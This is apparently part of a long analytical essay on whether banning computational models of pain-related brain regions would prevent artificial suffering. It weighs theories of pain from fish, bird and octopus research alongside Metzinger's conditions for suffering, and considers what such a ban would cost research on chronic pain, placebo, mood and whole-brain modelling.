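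Anatomical views tie suffering to a particular kind of brain structure. Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, defends one of the clearest of these views in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2015).

Key argues, in part, that nothing fish do requires pain. People with a complete spinal cord injury still pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus that they cannot feel. Fish without a forebrain flee from a net as nimbly as other fish and escape an electric shock just as quickly. Many also learn to avoid the shock, although they take longer. Fish that have lost a tail fin keep swimming against a current, whereas Key would expect an animal in pain to protect the injury.

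The fin is weak evidence, because a fish that stops swimming may drift away or get eaten, and hungry mice also pay less attention to a sore paw. Key's evidence from rats is stronger. After researchers cut the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem, rats still licked a paw injected with formalin, but morphine no longer reduced the licking. Key takes this to mean that morphine normally acts on an experience in the forebrain, and that licking alone is not a sign of pain.

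Key also argues that fish lack features of the human cortex that an animal needs to feel pain. He lists distinct sensory areas, maps of the body and the outside world within them, several layers of neurons, columns of neurons that cross the layers and work as units, and strong connections within and between areas. Signals have to travel back and forth along these connections. When researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt the signals returning to the primary visual cortex, for example, people can lose awareness of what they were shown. The pallium, the part of the fish forebrain that corresponds to our cortex, has no layers, and visual signals seem to spread through it diffusely.

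Key's list of features necessary for pain fits the exclusion rule poorly. Most of what he describes is ordinary sensory cortex. He discusses maps of painful stimuli in the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex and in the insula, and of these three areas the rule excludes only the insula. A detailed model of several connected sensory areas could have every feature he requires. Because Key says the features are necessary but not sufficient, his theory leaves open whether such a model would feel pain. It rules out pain in a model of the insula alone, which would lack the other areas, but the exclusion rule would bar that model.

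It is also unclear whether a simulated cortex counts as a cortex. In *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016), Key mentions computer models of the human brain that perform memory and reasoning tasks, and argues that if we assume they are not conscious, complex behaviour does not require awareness. A strict anatomist could say that a program only describes an anatomy and does not have one. In that case, computer models cannot suffer, and the exclusion rule is unnecessary for the same reason as on a biological view.

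### Birds, fish and octopuses

Another article by Key, *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), drew more than 40 published responses. Some supported him, but many of the critics thought he had mistaken the mammalian way of producing pain for the only way.

Several of them brought up birds, which have no layered cortex but behave in ways that are hard to explain if they feel nothing. Key had already allowed for birds in his 2015 article, where he accepts "functionally analogous counterparts" of the features on his list. He thinks separate regions of the bird pallium act like layers. Sinmez and colleagues cite a later anatomical study of pigeons and barn owls that gives him some support. It found repeated, column-like circuits in the sensory pallium, connected in both directions.

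This answer keeps birds among the animals that can feel pain, but it weakens the theory. If a differently built circuit qualifies because it works in the same way, then what matters is how the circuit works. Yew-Kwang Ng, one of Key's critics, made this point by comparing brains to aeroplanes, which can fly with jet engines instead of propellers. Key replied that his critics should then show which circuit in a fish's brainstem does the job of the cortex, and how. That is a fair demand to make of a scientific theory, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether a model is safe, because nobody has fully explained how the cortex produces pain either.

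Key's later work moves further in this direction. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) denies that insects have feelings, and its argument relies on a type of computation it calls hierarchical forward models, in which some circuits predict the results of processing in others. Its opponents argue that parts of the insect brain do the same computations as the vertebrate midbrain. Since both sides are now arguing about computations, an anatomical list would only be a shortcut for finding the relevant computations.

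Antonio and Hanna Damasio, who had studied the man with no insula, replied to Key that human feelings do not depend on the cortex alone. Stuart Derbyshire (2016) took a position in between in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*. He thinks circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, raw kind of pain, and that the cortex is clearly necessary only for knowing explicitly that one is in pain. If so, a model without a cortex could still suffer, because raw pain is no less unpleasant when its subject can neither describe it nor think about it.

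Experiments on fish have become more informative since Key's first article, but they are not decisive. In one that Sinmez and colleagues describe, dilute acid made zebrafish larvae swim less, and aspirin, lidocaine or morphine prevented this. Key could already explain this result, because painkillers can act on the spinal cord and brainstem without changing any experience. Another experiment is harder to explain as a reflex. Researchers exposed zebrafish to a substance that other zebrafish release as an alarm. The fish darted about, then kept almost still, then swam slowly while reacting to weaker threats than before. They still swam less after the researchers moved them to fresh water. Activity in the dorsal pallium, the area Key compares to our neocortex, stayed synchronised throughout this vigilant state, which depended on serotonin. But a lasting state of alertness need not feel unpleasant,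 as when people play hide-and-seek.

Octopuses are a better test of anatomical views because they are so distantly related to us. Walters (2018), in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, puts our last common ancestor at about 550 million years ago. Octopuses injected with acid in one arm groomed the spot and later avoided the chamber where they had been injected. They also came to prefer a chamber where researchers had numbed the arm with lidocaine, while octopuses that weren't given acid did not. This looks like relief, but the researchers did not test injured octopuses that received salt water instead of lidocaine, so it isn't certain that relief caused the preference.

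*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) uses lesion evidence to argue against octopus pain. An octopus that has lost one group of lobes, the inferior frontal system, can still use other lobes to learn from shocks paired with things it sees. If shocks hurt both in this kind of learning and in the kind that needs the inferior frontal system, pain would have to arise separately in several parts of the brain, which the paper argues is unlikely. This argument assumes that pain needs a special circuit. If pain instead depends on what a circuit computes, several circuits could produce it, which might also explain why Roger still felt pain after losing three supposedly essential regions.

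### What job would the circuit do?

On functional views, a state counts as suffering because of what it does, so any circuit that does the same thing would also produce suffering. A rule that excludes only particular circuits could therefore miss others that do the same thing. But a functional view also has to specify what a state must do to count as suffering, and there are at least three accounts of what makes a pain unpleasant.

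The first kind of view, which includes Bain's, is that an unpleasant pain represents something as bad. If you have a stone in your shoe, this explains well why the pain gives you a reason to take off the shoe. It explains less well why you would take a painkiller. Most people take one because the pain itself is bad, but if the pain only represents something bad happening to your foot, taking a pill is like switching off a smoke alarm during a fire.

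Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward proposed in 2019 that unpleasantness is a command, much as Klein thinks pain is. In their view, an unpleasant experience commands its own end, roughly "less of me!". This would explain why people take painkillers, which end the experience. But computers also run many instructions to stop a process, and few people think a washing machine suffers when it detects an unbalanced load, so something else has to explain why only some commands feel unpleasant.

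The remaining account treats unpleasantness as a signal that predictions are getting worse. Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed a version in 2013. If $F$ measures how badly the brain's predictions fit the signals it receives, valence is

$$\text{valence}(t) = -\frac{dF}{dt}$$

so things feel bad while the fit is getting worse and good while it is improving. This captures something true about moods. A person can be cheerful in a bad situation that is improving and miserable in a good one that is falling apart. It has more trouble with a steady toothache, which still hurts on the third day, when nothing about it is surprising. A defender could say that the brain never stops predicting a healthy tooth, but that would keep $F$ high rather than make it rise.

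None of the three accounts mentions the insula, the cingulate or the amygdala, and nothing in them rules out that a permitted region, or a part of the model with no counterpart in the brain, could represent harm, issue commands or track predictions. Excluding the insula, cingulate and amygdala might still remove much of this activity from a model, because they may well do these things in mammals.

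### How a removed value can grow back

Mahajan and Seymour, in *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system*, review several ways to model how people and animals learn to predict and avoid pain. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns how good or bad each situation is from the rewards and punishments that follow. A common version uses the prediction error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

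Here $V$ is the value the model currently gives to a situation, $r$ is the reward it has just received (negative for a punishment), and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. After each step the model adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(\text{now})$, and this fraction is called the learning rate.

Suppose situation A always leads to B, and B leads to a shock with $r = -1$, which ends the trial. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, and start all values at 0. On the first trial nothing surprising happens between A and B, so $V(A)$ stays at 0. The shock then produces an error of −1, and $V(B)$ falls to −0.5. On the second trial, the move from A to B already produces an error:

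$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) - 0 = -0.45$$

Half of this is −0.225, which becomes the new $V(A)$. The model now gives A a negative value, even though no shock has occurred there. With more trials, $V(B)$ approaches −1 and $V(A)$ approaches −0.9.

Suppose the model stores both values in the connections to one unit, and an engineer deletes that unit to prevent suffering. This removes the values, but another unit will relearn them in the same steps during retraining if it receives the same information about A and B, gets the same error signal and can change its connections. Its value for B will be −0.5 after one trial, and its value for A will be −0.225 after two. An inspector who checked only that the original unit was gone would not find the relearned values.

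This can't happen in a model with fixed connections. It also can't happen if the engineer removes the shock signal, because with $r$ at zero every error is zero and the model has nothing to learn. That is one reason to bar the nociceptive pathways from a model that learns. However, a simulated animal might still receive other negative signals, such as hunger or a lack of air, and learn negative values from those.

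Key's forebrainless fish may be an example of learning that moves elsewhere in the brain. Many of them learned to avoid shocks, though more slowly than intact fish, so other parts of the brain must have been able to store something like $V$. Key concludes that such learning doesn't require pain. Someone with a functional view could instead conclude that removing the forebrain doesn't remove whatever matters about pain. The experiments fit both conclusions because they didn't measure whether the fish felt pain.

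A negative number is not suffering. A student can work through the calculation above by hand without anyone suffering. The minus signs on the values are also a convention. If we add 1 to every reward, so that a shock counts as 0 and an uneventful step as 1, and start every value at 10, including the value of whatever follows the trial, every prediction error stays the same. $V(B)$ falls to 9.5 on the first trial and $V(A)$ to 9.775 on the second, and a model that could choose would avoid A exactly as before. If the original model suffered because of what its values do, this one would have to suffer too, although all its values are positive.

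The prediction errors are still negative in both versions, so perhaps the unpleasantness lies there. But once the model has fully learned to expect the shock, the error when it arrives is

$$\delta = -1 + 0.9 \times 0 - (-1) = 0$$

Unpleasantness can't simply be $\delta$, because a shock would then stop hurting as soon as the model predicted it. But a dentist's drill still hurts people who know exactly when it will touch a nerve.

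### Metzinger's conditions

Negative values alone may not be enough for suffering. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) names four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer, whatever it is made of.

Metzinger argues that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own. It must have states with negative valence that become part of this self-model, so that it wants them to end and cannot get away from them. Finally, the self-model must be transparent, meaning that the system does not experience it as a model. Ordinary dreams are transparent in this sense because the dreamer takes them for reality, whereas a lucid dreamer knows that the dream is a dream.

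Metzinger claims that each of the four conditions is necessary for suffering, so blocking any one of them would prevent it, but he doesn't claim that the four together guarantee it. The learning model with its two values fails at least the self-model condition, since it contains no representation of itself.

The exclusion rule tries to block only negative valence, but Metzinger thinks that nobody should deliberately create even a rudimentary conscious self. He calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He also argues that a robot with a transparent model of its own body would identify with any negative state that became part of that model. The exclusion rule permits modeling the somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body. On Metzinger's account, connecting a model of somatosensory and motor cortex to a virtual body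 could be more worrying than running a model of the amygdala in isolation.

The weakest of Metzinger's conditions may be the self-model. He supports it with evidence that people can be conscious without any sense of self, for example in some states of deep meditation. This shows that consciousness doesn't require a self, but it doesn't show that suffering requires one. The states he has in mind have hardly any content, so we can learn little from them about what agony without a self would be like. If such agony is possible, a designer who left out the self-model to prevent suffering could still create it while believing it to be impossible.

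### Agarwal and Edelman's alternative

In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) start from an earlier version of Metzinger's account and look for a machine that is conscious and useful but doesn't suffer. They want to keep negative valence because they think a machine needs preferences to learn and act well. They cite simulations in which a mixture of positive and negative states motivated agents better than positive states alone. They also want to keep a self-model, and they expect that the machine would be slower if it could fully see that the self-model is a model.

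Agarwal and Edelman's main proposal is to design a machine that identifies with bare awareness, the state that some meditators describe as consciousness without an object. People normally identify with their self-model, so when it contains pain, they are in pain. In the proposed machine, negative states would still occur and guide behaviour, but they would not happen to anyone. Metzinger connects bare awareness with the signal that keeps the human brain awake, so engineers would build a similar signal into the machine and train the machine to attend to it. Agarwal and Edelman also suggest giving the machine relevant philosophy to read, perhaps including their own paper.

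Agarwal and Edelman also offer two ideas that don't involve meditation. In many learning systems, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) judges the results. A machine whose self-model included both might suffer less from the critic's judgements, because it would see where they came from and could watch itself make progress. They admit that this wouldn't help a machine with an impossible goal. Their second idea is to switch the self-model off during routine work and restore it only for new skills, difficult choices or danger, but danger is also when a machine would be most likely to suffer.

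The biggest problem with the main proposal is that it is hard to check whether it has worked. A machine that has read about selfless awareness and trained to achieve it will probably say that it has no self and doesn't suffer. It might say the same if the training had changed only its reports. Inspecting its values wouldn't show which had happened, because the proposal leaves the negative values in place. The exclusion rule is much easier to check, though it may remove the wrong things.

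### The exclusion rule on each view

The table assumes a computer model that follows the rule. "Effective" means the model could not suffer if the view is right, and "insufficient" means it still might.

| View | Verdict on the rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only living tissue can suffer | Unnecessary | No computer model can suffer, though an assembloid might |
| Suffering requires the barred circuits themselves | Effective | The model lacks something it would need |
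| Pain requires connected, layered sensory cortex or an equivalent (Key) | Insufficient for models of several cortical areas; unnecessary for a single area | The permitted regions can have all the features on Key's list |
| Any circuit that represents harm as bad will do | Insufficient | Permitted regions could represent harm too |
| Any circuit that issues the right command will do | Insufficient | The command could come from a part that the rule doesn't name |
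| Any circuit that signals worsening predictions will do | Insufficient, above all for models that learn | Other units can take over the predictions |
| Suffering requires Metzinger's four conditions | Effective only if it removes all negative valence | The rule doesn't address the other three conditions |
| Suffering requires identifying with negative states (Agarwal and Edelman) | Unnecessary if their redesign works; otherwise insufficient | The redesign keeps negative states, and the rule may leave some behind |

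## Pain research that the rule would stop

Much of the harm from the exclusion rule would fall on people in chronic pain. Existing treatments don't work for many of them, and researchers looking for better ones usually have to study the circuits that the rule excludes. Some of this work could continue with data from other brain regions, but work on the excluded circuits themselves would have to stop.

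### Reading chronic pain from electrodes

Doctors have no objective measure of chronic pain, so they ask patients to rate it. In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) looked for an objective measure in the brain activity of four people with severe nerve pain that no treatment had controlled. Three had pain after a stroke, and the fourth had phantom limb pain. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the anterior cingulate and the orbitofrontal cortex. For between 78 and 184 days, the participants rated their pain at home several times a day while the implants recorded 30 seconds of brain activity.

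The main model is very simple. It takes the power $p_k$ in each frequency band at each site and computes

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ come from that participant's earlier recordings. If $s$ is above zero, the model predicts more pain than the participant's median rating, and otherwise less. The researchers scored accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random high-pain recording above a random low-pain one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best models for the four participants scored 0.67, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.80.

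These scores probably overstate the models' performance a little, because the researchers tried nine combinations of regions and hemispheres for three of the participants. The models also predicted the exact intensity rating poorly. Shirvalkar and colleagues acknowledge that they may have detected something that accompanies pain, such as arousal or attention.

The exclusion rule would bar this weighted sum because its weights come from cingulate recordings. Shirvalkar describes his team's work as building "computational models of how those parts of the brain work" (Oman Observer, *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise*). But this model only adds up a few numbers, and it is hard to see what in it could suffer.

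A version without the cingulate would partly work, because signals from the orbitofrontal cortex on the side opposite the pain were enough to tell high pain from low in all four participants. The rule would permit this version if it bans only the listed regions, but not if it allows only sensory and motor regions.

The cingulate seems to matter more for how bad the pain feels. Two participants also rated unpleasantness, and for both, the best single-region predictions came from the cingulate, with scores of 0.69 and 0.84. The researchers could decode pain from applied heat in only two participants, and only with cingulate data. These differences may not hold up in a larger sample, but an orbitofrontal decoder might track the strength of chronic pain while missing some of its unpleasantness, which is what patients most want treated.

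### Stimulation that responds to pain

Surgeons at the University of California, San Francisco, first tried deep brain stimulation for chronic pain in 1972. The relief faded, both there and in later trials elsewhere, and researchers came to suspect that the brain adapts to constant current (UCSF, 2025). A device that could detect pain would not have to stimulate constantly, only when the pain rises.

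Shirvalkar's group has tested such a device. *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, a preprint, describes six patients who spent ten days in hospital while the researchers stimulated different parts of their brains. Five had worthwhile relief and received permanent implants, which used models of each patient's pain signals to time the stimulation. In a double-blind comparison, the implants' stimulation worked better than a sham. Lindell reports in *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* that pain intensity fell by 50% on average with the real treatment and rose with the sham. Daily steps increased by 18% with the real treatment and 1% with the sham. Some patients benefited for more than three years, but two had serious complications from the surgery.

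The comparison with sham doesn't show how much the pain models contributed. The researchers had also chosen the best sites for each patient, and that alone might explain the result. To find out, they would have to compare the responsive device with constant stimulation at the same sites.

A team at Stanford has had some success in finding the right places in the brain to stimulate for chronic pain. *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain* (Sanders, 2026) reports on the team's first three patients, who each had about a week of brain mapping. According to Origo's *Megtalálhatják a fájdalom ellenszerét az agyban* (2026), all three had severe facial pain, and the researchers spent three days stimulating different regions through temporary electrodes. Two patients improved. One of them has since received four permanent electrodes and was still better a year later. This kind of search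 can rely mostly on electrical stimulation and the patient's answers, so the exclusion rule need not stop it.

The San Francisco devices would be harder to adapt. Each patient has one electrode for sensing and one for stimulation in each hemisphere. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026) compares sites between the temporary and permanent implants, including at least one in the cingulate for each of the five patients. The two operations were about six weeks apart on average, and the main rhythm at each site stayed within 1 Hz between them, so what a team learns in hospital about a patient's signals probably stays useful.

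Because the exclusion rule applies to models and not to surgery, a surgeon could still stimulate the cingulate or burn away part of it. But researchers could not model the cingulate's activity to make the stimulation gentler.

### Signatures of pain in brain scans

Researchers use similar weighted sums to estimate pain from functional MRI. They give each small cube of brain a weight, multiply it by the activity there and add up the results. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* describes the best-known set of weights, the Neurologic Pain Signature, which covers parts of the cingulate, the insula and the somatosensory cortex. In four studies, the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and seeing distressing pictures related to social rejection in 90% to 100% of participants. The opioid remifentanil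 greatly reduced the signature's response. A drug company could use the signature to check whether a new painkiller changes the brain's response to pain or only what people say about their pain.

A single scan is much less informative. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined this signature with a second one, which captures variation in pain that the strength of the stimulus doesn't explain. Together they accounted for 25.7% of the variance in ratings of individual stimuli. Averaging over groups of 25 trials with similar ratings raised the figure to 89.4%, because much of the noise cancelled out. The signatures may therefore be good enough to compare treatments, but a doctor could not use them to measure how much a patient hurts at a given moment. They also miss some aspects of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive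 pain* found that earlier signatures could not predict people's facial expressions, and developed a separate one to do so.

Evidence is mixed on whether a signature would work without the barred regions. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia* cites evidence that activity in the visual cortex, which gets no direct injury signals, can be enough to predict acute pain. But Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed*, found that models combining several brain systems were about 20% more accurate than those based on the best single region or network. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* describes a whole-brain model that also did better than single regions, although its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.6% on held-out data.

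The permitted regions may be enough for some purposes. In *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature*, Chowdhury, Bi and colleagues (2025) gave 150 healthy volunteers an injection that makes the jaw ache for days. They used the speed of a rhythm over the sensorimotor cortex and how easily magnetic pulses could excite the motor cortex to predict who would feel more pain. When tested on 50 people not used to build it, their model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5.

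Other research questions are about affect itself. *Brain dysconnectivity patterns associated with chronic back pain development* (Wunderlich, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 people with recent back pain and 43 healthy people to test whether brain networks for valuation, emotion and learning help explain whose pain becomes chronic. Researchers could not test that idea with a model limited to sensory and motor cortex. They may also struggle to tell whether a signature that uses only permitted regions responds to pain or to attention unless they can compare it with one that uses the excluded regions.

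### Testing treatments on a simulated spinal cord

Models of the dorsal horn, where the spinal cord amplifies or suppresses injury signals, let researchers try a treatment on many possible versions of the circuit. In the two-population model described earlier, touch becomes painful when net excitation (excitation minus inhibition) reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 units, touch supplies 16 units of excitation and healthy inhibition removes 8. Net excitation is 8, so touch doesn't hurt. If a nerve injury halves the firing of the inhibitory neurons, they remove only 4 units, and net excitation rises to 12, so touch hurts. A drug that strengthens these neurons' connections by 60% lowers it to 9.6, and touch stops hurting. But if the inhibitory neurons have stopped firing altogether, strengthening their connections has no effect, net excitation stays at 16, and the patient would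 need a different drug.

Models can also help with spinal cord stimulation, which is already a common treatment. In *Modeling effects of spinal cord stimulation on wide-dynamic range dorsal horn neurons* (2014), Tianhe Zhang, John Janik and Warren Grill simulated a small dorsal horn circuit and varied the frequency of the pulses. Frequencies between 30 and 100 pulses a second suppressed the neuron that projects to the brain, while lower and higher ones excited it. When the researchers weakened the circuit's inhibition, the suppressing range narrowed. A clinic could spend months looking for such an effect in patients, because they can judge the treatment only by how they feel that week.

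When a patient bends or lies down, the distance between a stimulator's electrodes and the spinal cord changes, and so does the effect of each pulse. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* explains that newer, closed-loop stimulators measure the cord's response to every pulse and correct the strength. The exclusion rule might allow this controller, since the response it measures comes mostly from touch fibres. But the rule would bar the model that helps explain why stimulating touch fibres relieves pain, because that model has to include the nociceptive pathways.

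### Expectation and placebo

People who expect less pain often feel less. In *Placebo analgesia: a predictive coding perspective* (2014), Christian Büchel and colleagues proposed that the brain combines what it expects with the incoming signal and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. If someone expects pain of strength $m$ and the signal alone would produce pain of strength $x$, the pain felt is

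$$\text{pain} = \frac{\pi_m\,m + \pi_x\,x}{\pi_m + \pi_x}$$

where $\pi_m$ and $\pi_x$ are the precisions of the expectation and the signal. Suppose a burn would normally rate 7 out of 10, but the patient has taken a dummy pill and expects a 3. If both precisions are equal, the burn feels like a 5. If the expectation is twice as precise, perhaps because the same pill seemed to work last time, it feels like about 4.3.

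Researchers can fit this equation to people's ratings alone, without specifying any brain region. The result isn't a brain-derived model, so the exclusion rule doesn't apply. But they would lose any model of how an expectation changes the signal, because the rule excludes both the cingulate neurons that produced placebo-like relief in mice and the dorsal horn, where Falk Eippert and colleagues found in 2009 that a placebo cream reduced people's response to painful heat. Shirvalkar and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex also combines expectation with context, but a model of that region alone could not show how the relief reaches the spinal cord.

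This would matter for drug development as well as theory. Many promising painkillers fail in trials because patients on the placebo also improve. A company that understood the placebo response better might design trials that detect a drug's real effect.

### Mice and simulated mice

Under the rule, some pain research would move from simulations to animals, or stay with animals when it could have moved to simulations. In a 2015 talk summarised in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg said that simulations show promise as replacements for many animal experiments. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to phase out some animal tests of new drugs, with computer models and organoids among the replacements, and the National Institutes of Health announced that it would try to reduce the use of animals in the research it funds. The FDA's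 plan is mostly about safety tests, so it affects pain research less directly.

The number of animals used in pain research is uncertain. The European Commission counted more than nine million uses of animals in research in 2017 and classed about 11%, or roughly a million, as severe. It sorts these uses by broad purpose and gives no separate figure for pain studies. The United States has no comparable count because its Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover rats and mice bred for research, the usual animals in pain experiments.

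Suppose a model could replace a study that causes lasting pain in 100 mice. Let $q$ be the probability that the model can suffer, and assume that if it can, each run is as bad as the study is for one mouse. After $n$ runs, the expected suffering is $qn$ mice's worth, so the model is the better choice if

$$qn < 100$$

The table gives $qn$ for three probabilities and three numbers of runs.

| Probability that the model can suffer | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 10 million runs |
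|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| One in a thousand | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One in ten | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If $q$ is one in a million, the model is better in every column. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the model breaks even at 100,000 runs, which a researcher testing many combinations of settings could easily reach. Nobody knows how to estimate $q$ to within a factor of a thousand, so for complex models the result depends heavily on a guess.

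The assumption that a run is as bad as a mouse's whole ordeal probably overstates the harm of a run. A mouse with an injured nerve may be in pain for two weeks, while a simulation often covers a few seconds of brain time. If each run lasts ten seconds and hurts as much from moment to moment, about 121,000 runs would equal one mouse's pain. But a model rarely replaces a whole study, because researchers usually need animal data to build it and more animals to check its predictions. If it spares only ten of the 100 mice, the break-even number of runs falls to a tenth.

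The average also obscures the risk of large-scale harm. If the model can't suffer, no run does harm, but if it can, all of them may. Someone who cares most about avoiding a moral disaster might refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million painful runs, even if the mice were certain to suffer instead.

The exclusion rule's benefit depends on how much it lowers $q$, the chance that the complete model suffers, so none of this is yet an argument for the rule. If removing the barred circuits reduces $q$ from 2% to 1%, half the risk remains, and the model may no longer be good enough to spare any mice.

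### Exempting simple models

A good reply to concerns about losing this research is that a sensible rule would exempt most present models, because they are too simple to raise concern about suffering. The pain decoder and the imaging signatures are weighted sums, and the smallest dorsal horn model has two voltages. A reasonable person could think the probability that any of them suffers is too low to matter over any realistic number of runs.

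The exemption would need careful wording. It could cover any model that turns a recording into a prediction and keeps no memory of earlier recordings. That would include the weighted sums but not a second decoder that Shirvalkar and colleagues tested as a possible guide for stimulation, because that decoder keeps a running estimate of the brain's state. Exempting models below a certain size or number of connected regions would include that decoder as well, and could include the dorsal horn models as long as nobody connected them to a simulated brain.

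An exemption like this would allow nearly all the research described so far, but it would not help with more realistic models. A whole-brain model that reproduced how chronic pain changes sleep, mood and attention might replace far more animals than a weighted sum can, but the features that made it useful would also make it more likely to suffer.

### When distress is the subject

For some disorders, that conflict may be unavoidable. A person with post-traumatic stress disorder may hear a slammed door as a gunshot. An organoid can show how brain tissue reacts to stress hormones, but it cannot hear and has no past experiences, so it cannot misinterpret a noise. To study this mistake, researchers might have to build something that senses its surroundings and then deliberately put it under stress. An assembloid with sense organs or an emulation with a simulated body could be a candidate.

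Nobody knows at what point such a system would begin to suffer, so researchers can't be sure of staying below it. The most direct way to find that point would be to create systems that suffer and see what they have in common. Researchers could instead carry on without knowing and accept that some systems may suffer. The case for accepting this is that people with the disorder are certainly suffering now, and that most societies already allow painful experiments on animals for the same reason.

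A model doesn't always have to share the patient's distress to be useful, though that case assumes it does. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a painkiller that blocks a sodium channel in nociceptors. Researchers can study that channel in a single cell, although the company still had to test the drug on people in pain. But the approval was for acute pain. In an earlier trial for sciatica, patients on a placebo improved about as much as those on the drug, so chronic pain may require models that include more of the brain.

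Ethics committees limit how much pain an animal experiment may cause and for how long, and they ask whether a less harmful method would do. If a brain model is useful because, like an animal, it can be distressed, the researchers who run it should have to observe the same limits and answer the same question.

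## Research on reward, mood and epilepsy that the rule would stop

Like pain researchers, people who study epilepsy, depression and mood need the barred circuits. Epileptic seizures often start in or near the amygdala or the insula, surgeons treat severe depression by stimulating part of the cingulate, and psychologists want to know how the brain turns gains and losses into moods. Some of this work relies on models of the whole brain, which the exclusion rule would either ban or leave incomplete.

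### One equation per region

A whole-brain model is a region-level model that covers most of the brain, or at least most of its cortex. Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, built such models for people, macaques and mice. Two linked numbers, $x_n$ and $y_n$, describe the activity of region $n$ as it swings up and down. The equation for the first is

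$$\frac{dx_n}{dt} = (a - x_n^2 - y_n^2)\,x_n - \omega_n y_n + \sum_p G_{np}\,(x_p - x_n) + \text{noise}$$

and the one for $y_n$ is nearly the same. The first two terms describe the region on its own. Because $a$ is slightly below zero, a disturbance makes the region swing at its natural frequency, set by $\omega_n$, and then die down, while random noise keeps disturbing it. The sum is the coupling term, which adds up the influence of every connected region $p$. A positive $G_{np}$ pulls region $n$ towards the activity of region $p$, and a negative one pushes it away.

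Luppi and colleagues started from measured anatomical connections, ran the model, and compared the correlations between its regions with those in real brain scans. They then adjusted each connection slightly and repeated the process until the match stopped improving. Most earlier models allowed only positive connections. When Luppi and colleagues also allowed negative ones, the average correlation between the simulated and real patterns rose from 0.51 to 0.74 in 100 people, and rose in both animal species too. About a quarter of the connections in the human models became negative. These negative connections seem to keep regions from exciting one another so much that activity synchronizes across almost the whole brain.

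The negative connections were weaker than the positive ones and tended to link distant regions with different kinds of cells and receptors. Yet the match quickly got worse when the researchers removed them, so a region with only weak connections may still matter to the rest of the model.

### Deleting eight regions, or twelve

A common atlas for these models divides each side of the brain into 34 areas of cortex and seven deeper structures, for 82 regions in all. The exclusion rule would remove eight regions (the two insulae, the two amygdalae and four anterior cingulate areas). Excluding the rest of the cingulate would remove four more. Those twelve regions make up 15% of the atlas, but 906 of its 3,321 possible pairs of regions, or 27%, include at least one of them.

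Deletion also changes the equations of the regions that remain. The coupling term can be split in two:

$$\sum_p G_{np}\,(x_p - x_n) = \sum_p G_{np}\,x_p \;-\; x_n\sum_p G_{np}$$

The connections to region $n$ carry input from its neighbours and, if they are mostly positive, also damp the region's own activity. Deleting a neighbour removes some of both the input and the damping. Suppose $a$ is −0.02, as in Luppi's models, and the connections to region $n$ add up to 0.10. If we ignore new input, a small disturbance in the region decays at a rate of 0.12. If the amygdala supplied 0.06 of the connection total, deleting it halves the decay rate to 0.06, so disturbances last about twice as long.

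Silencing the amygdala by holding its activity at zero would differ from deleting it, because the input would disappear but the brake would remain. In the connectome equation, deleting a neuron and silencing it had the same effect. A regulator who treats the two as equivalent would therefore be right about only some models.

A modeller could also fit the remaining connections again after the deletion. Suppose all the deleted region $d$ ever did was follow the weighted average of its neighbours. The model would then behave exactly as before if the modeller changed the connection between each pair of those neighbours to

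$$G'_{nm} = G_{nm} + \frac{G_{nd}\,G_{dm}}{\sum_p G_{dp}}$$

Refitting would recover only part of the loss, because real regions do more than average their neighbours and Luppi's method adjusts only connections that exist in the anatomy. The part it recovers would be the influence of the excluded region, which the rule was supposed to remove.

No study seems to have deleted the barred regions from a whole-brain model and measured how much worse the model then matched brain scans. The main human models in Luppi's study cover only the cortex, so they have no amygdala to delete. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues came closer in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (2009). They divided the cortex into 998 patches, deleted 50 neighbouring patches at a time, and counted how many correlations between the surviving patches changed significantly. A lesion centred on the right anterior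 cingulate changed 26,384 of them, about 6%. Lesions of the same size in visual and sensorimotor cortex changed 1,621 and 1,851.

The cingulate lesion also removed a good deal of nearby frontal cortex, so the loss of the cingulate may not account for all of the change. The count measures how much the model changed, not how much worse it became. For a person who has lost the same tissue, the damaged model may be more accurate than the intact one.

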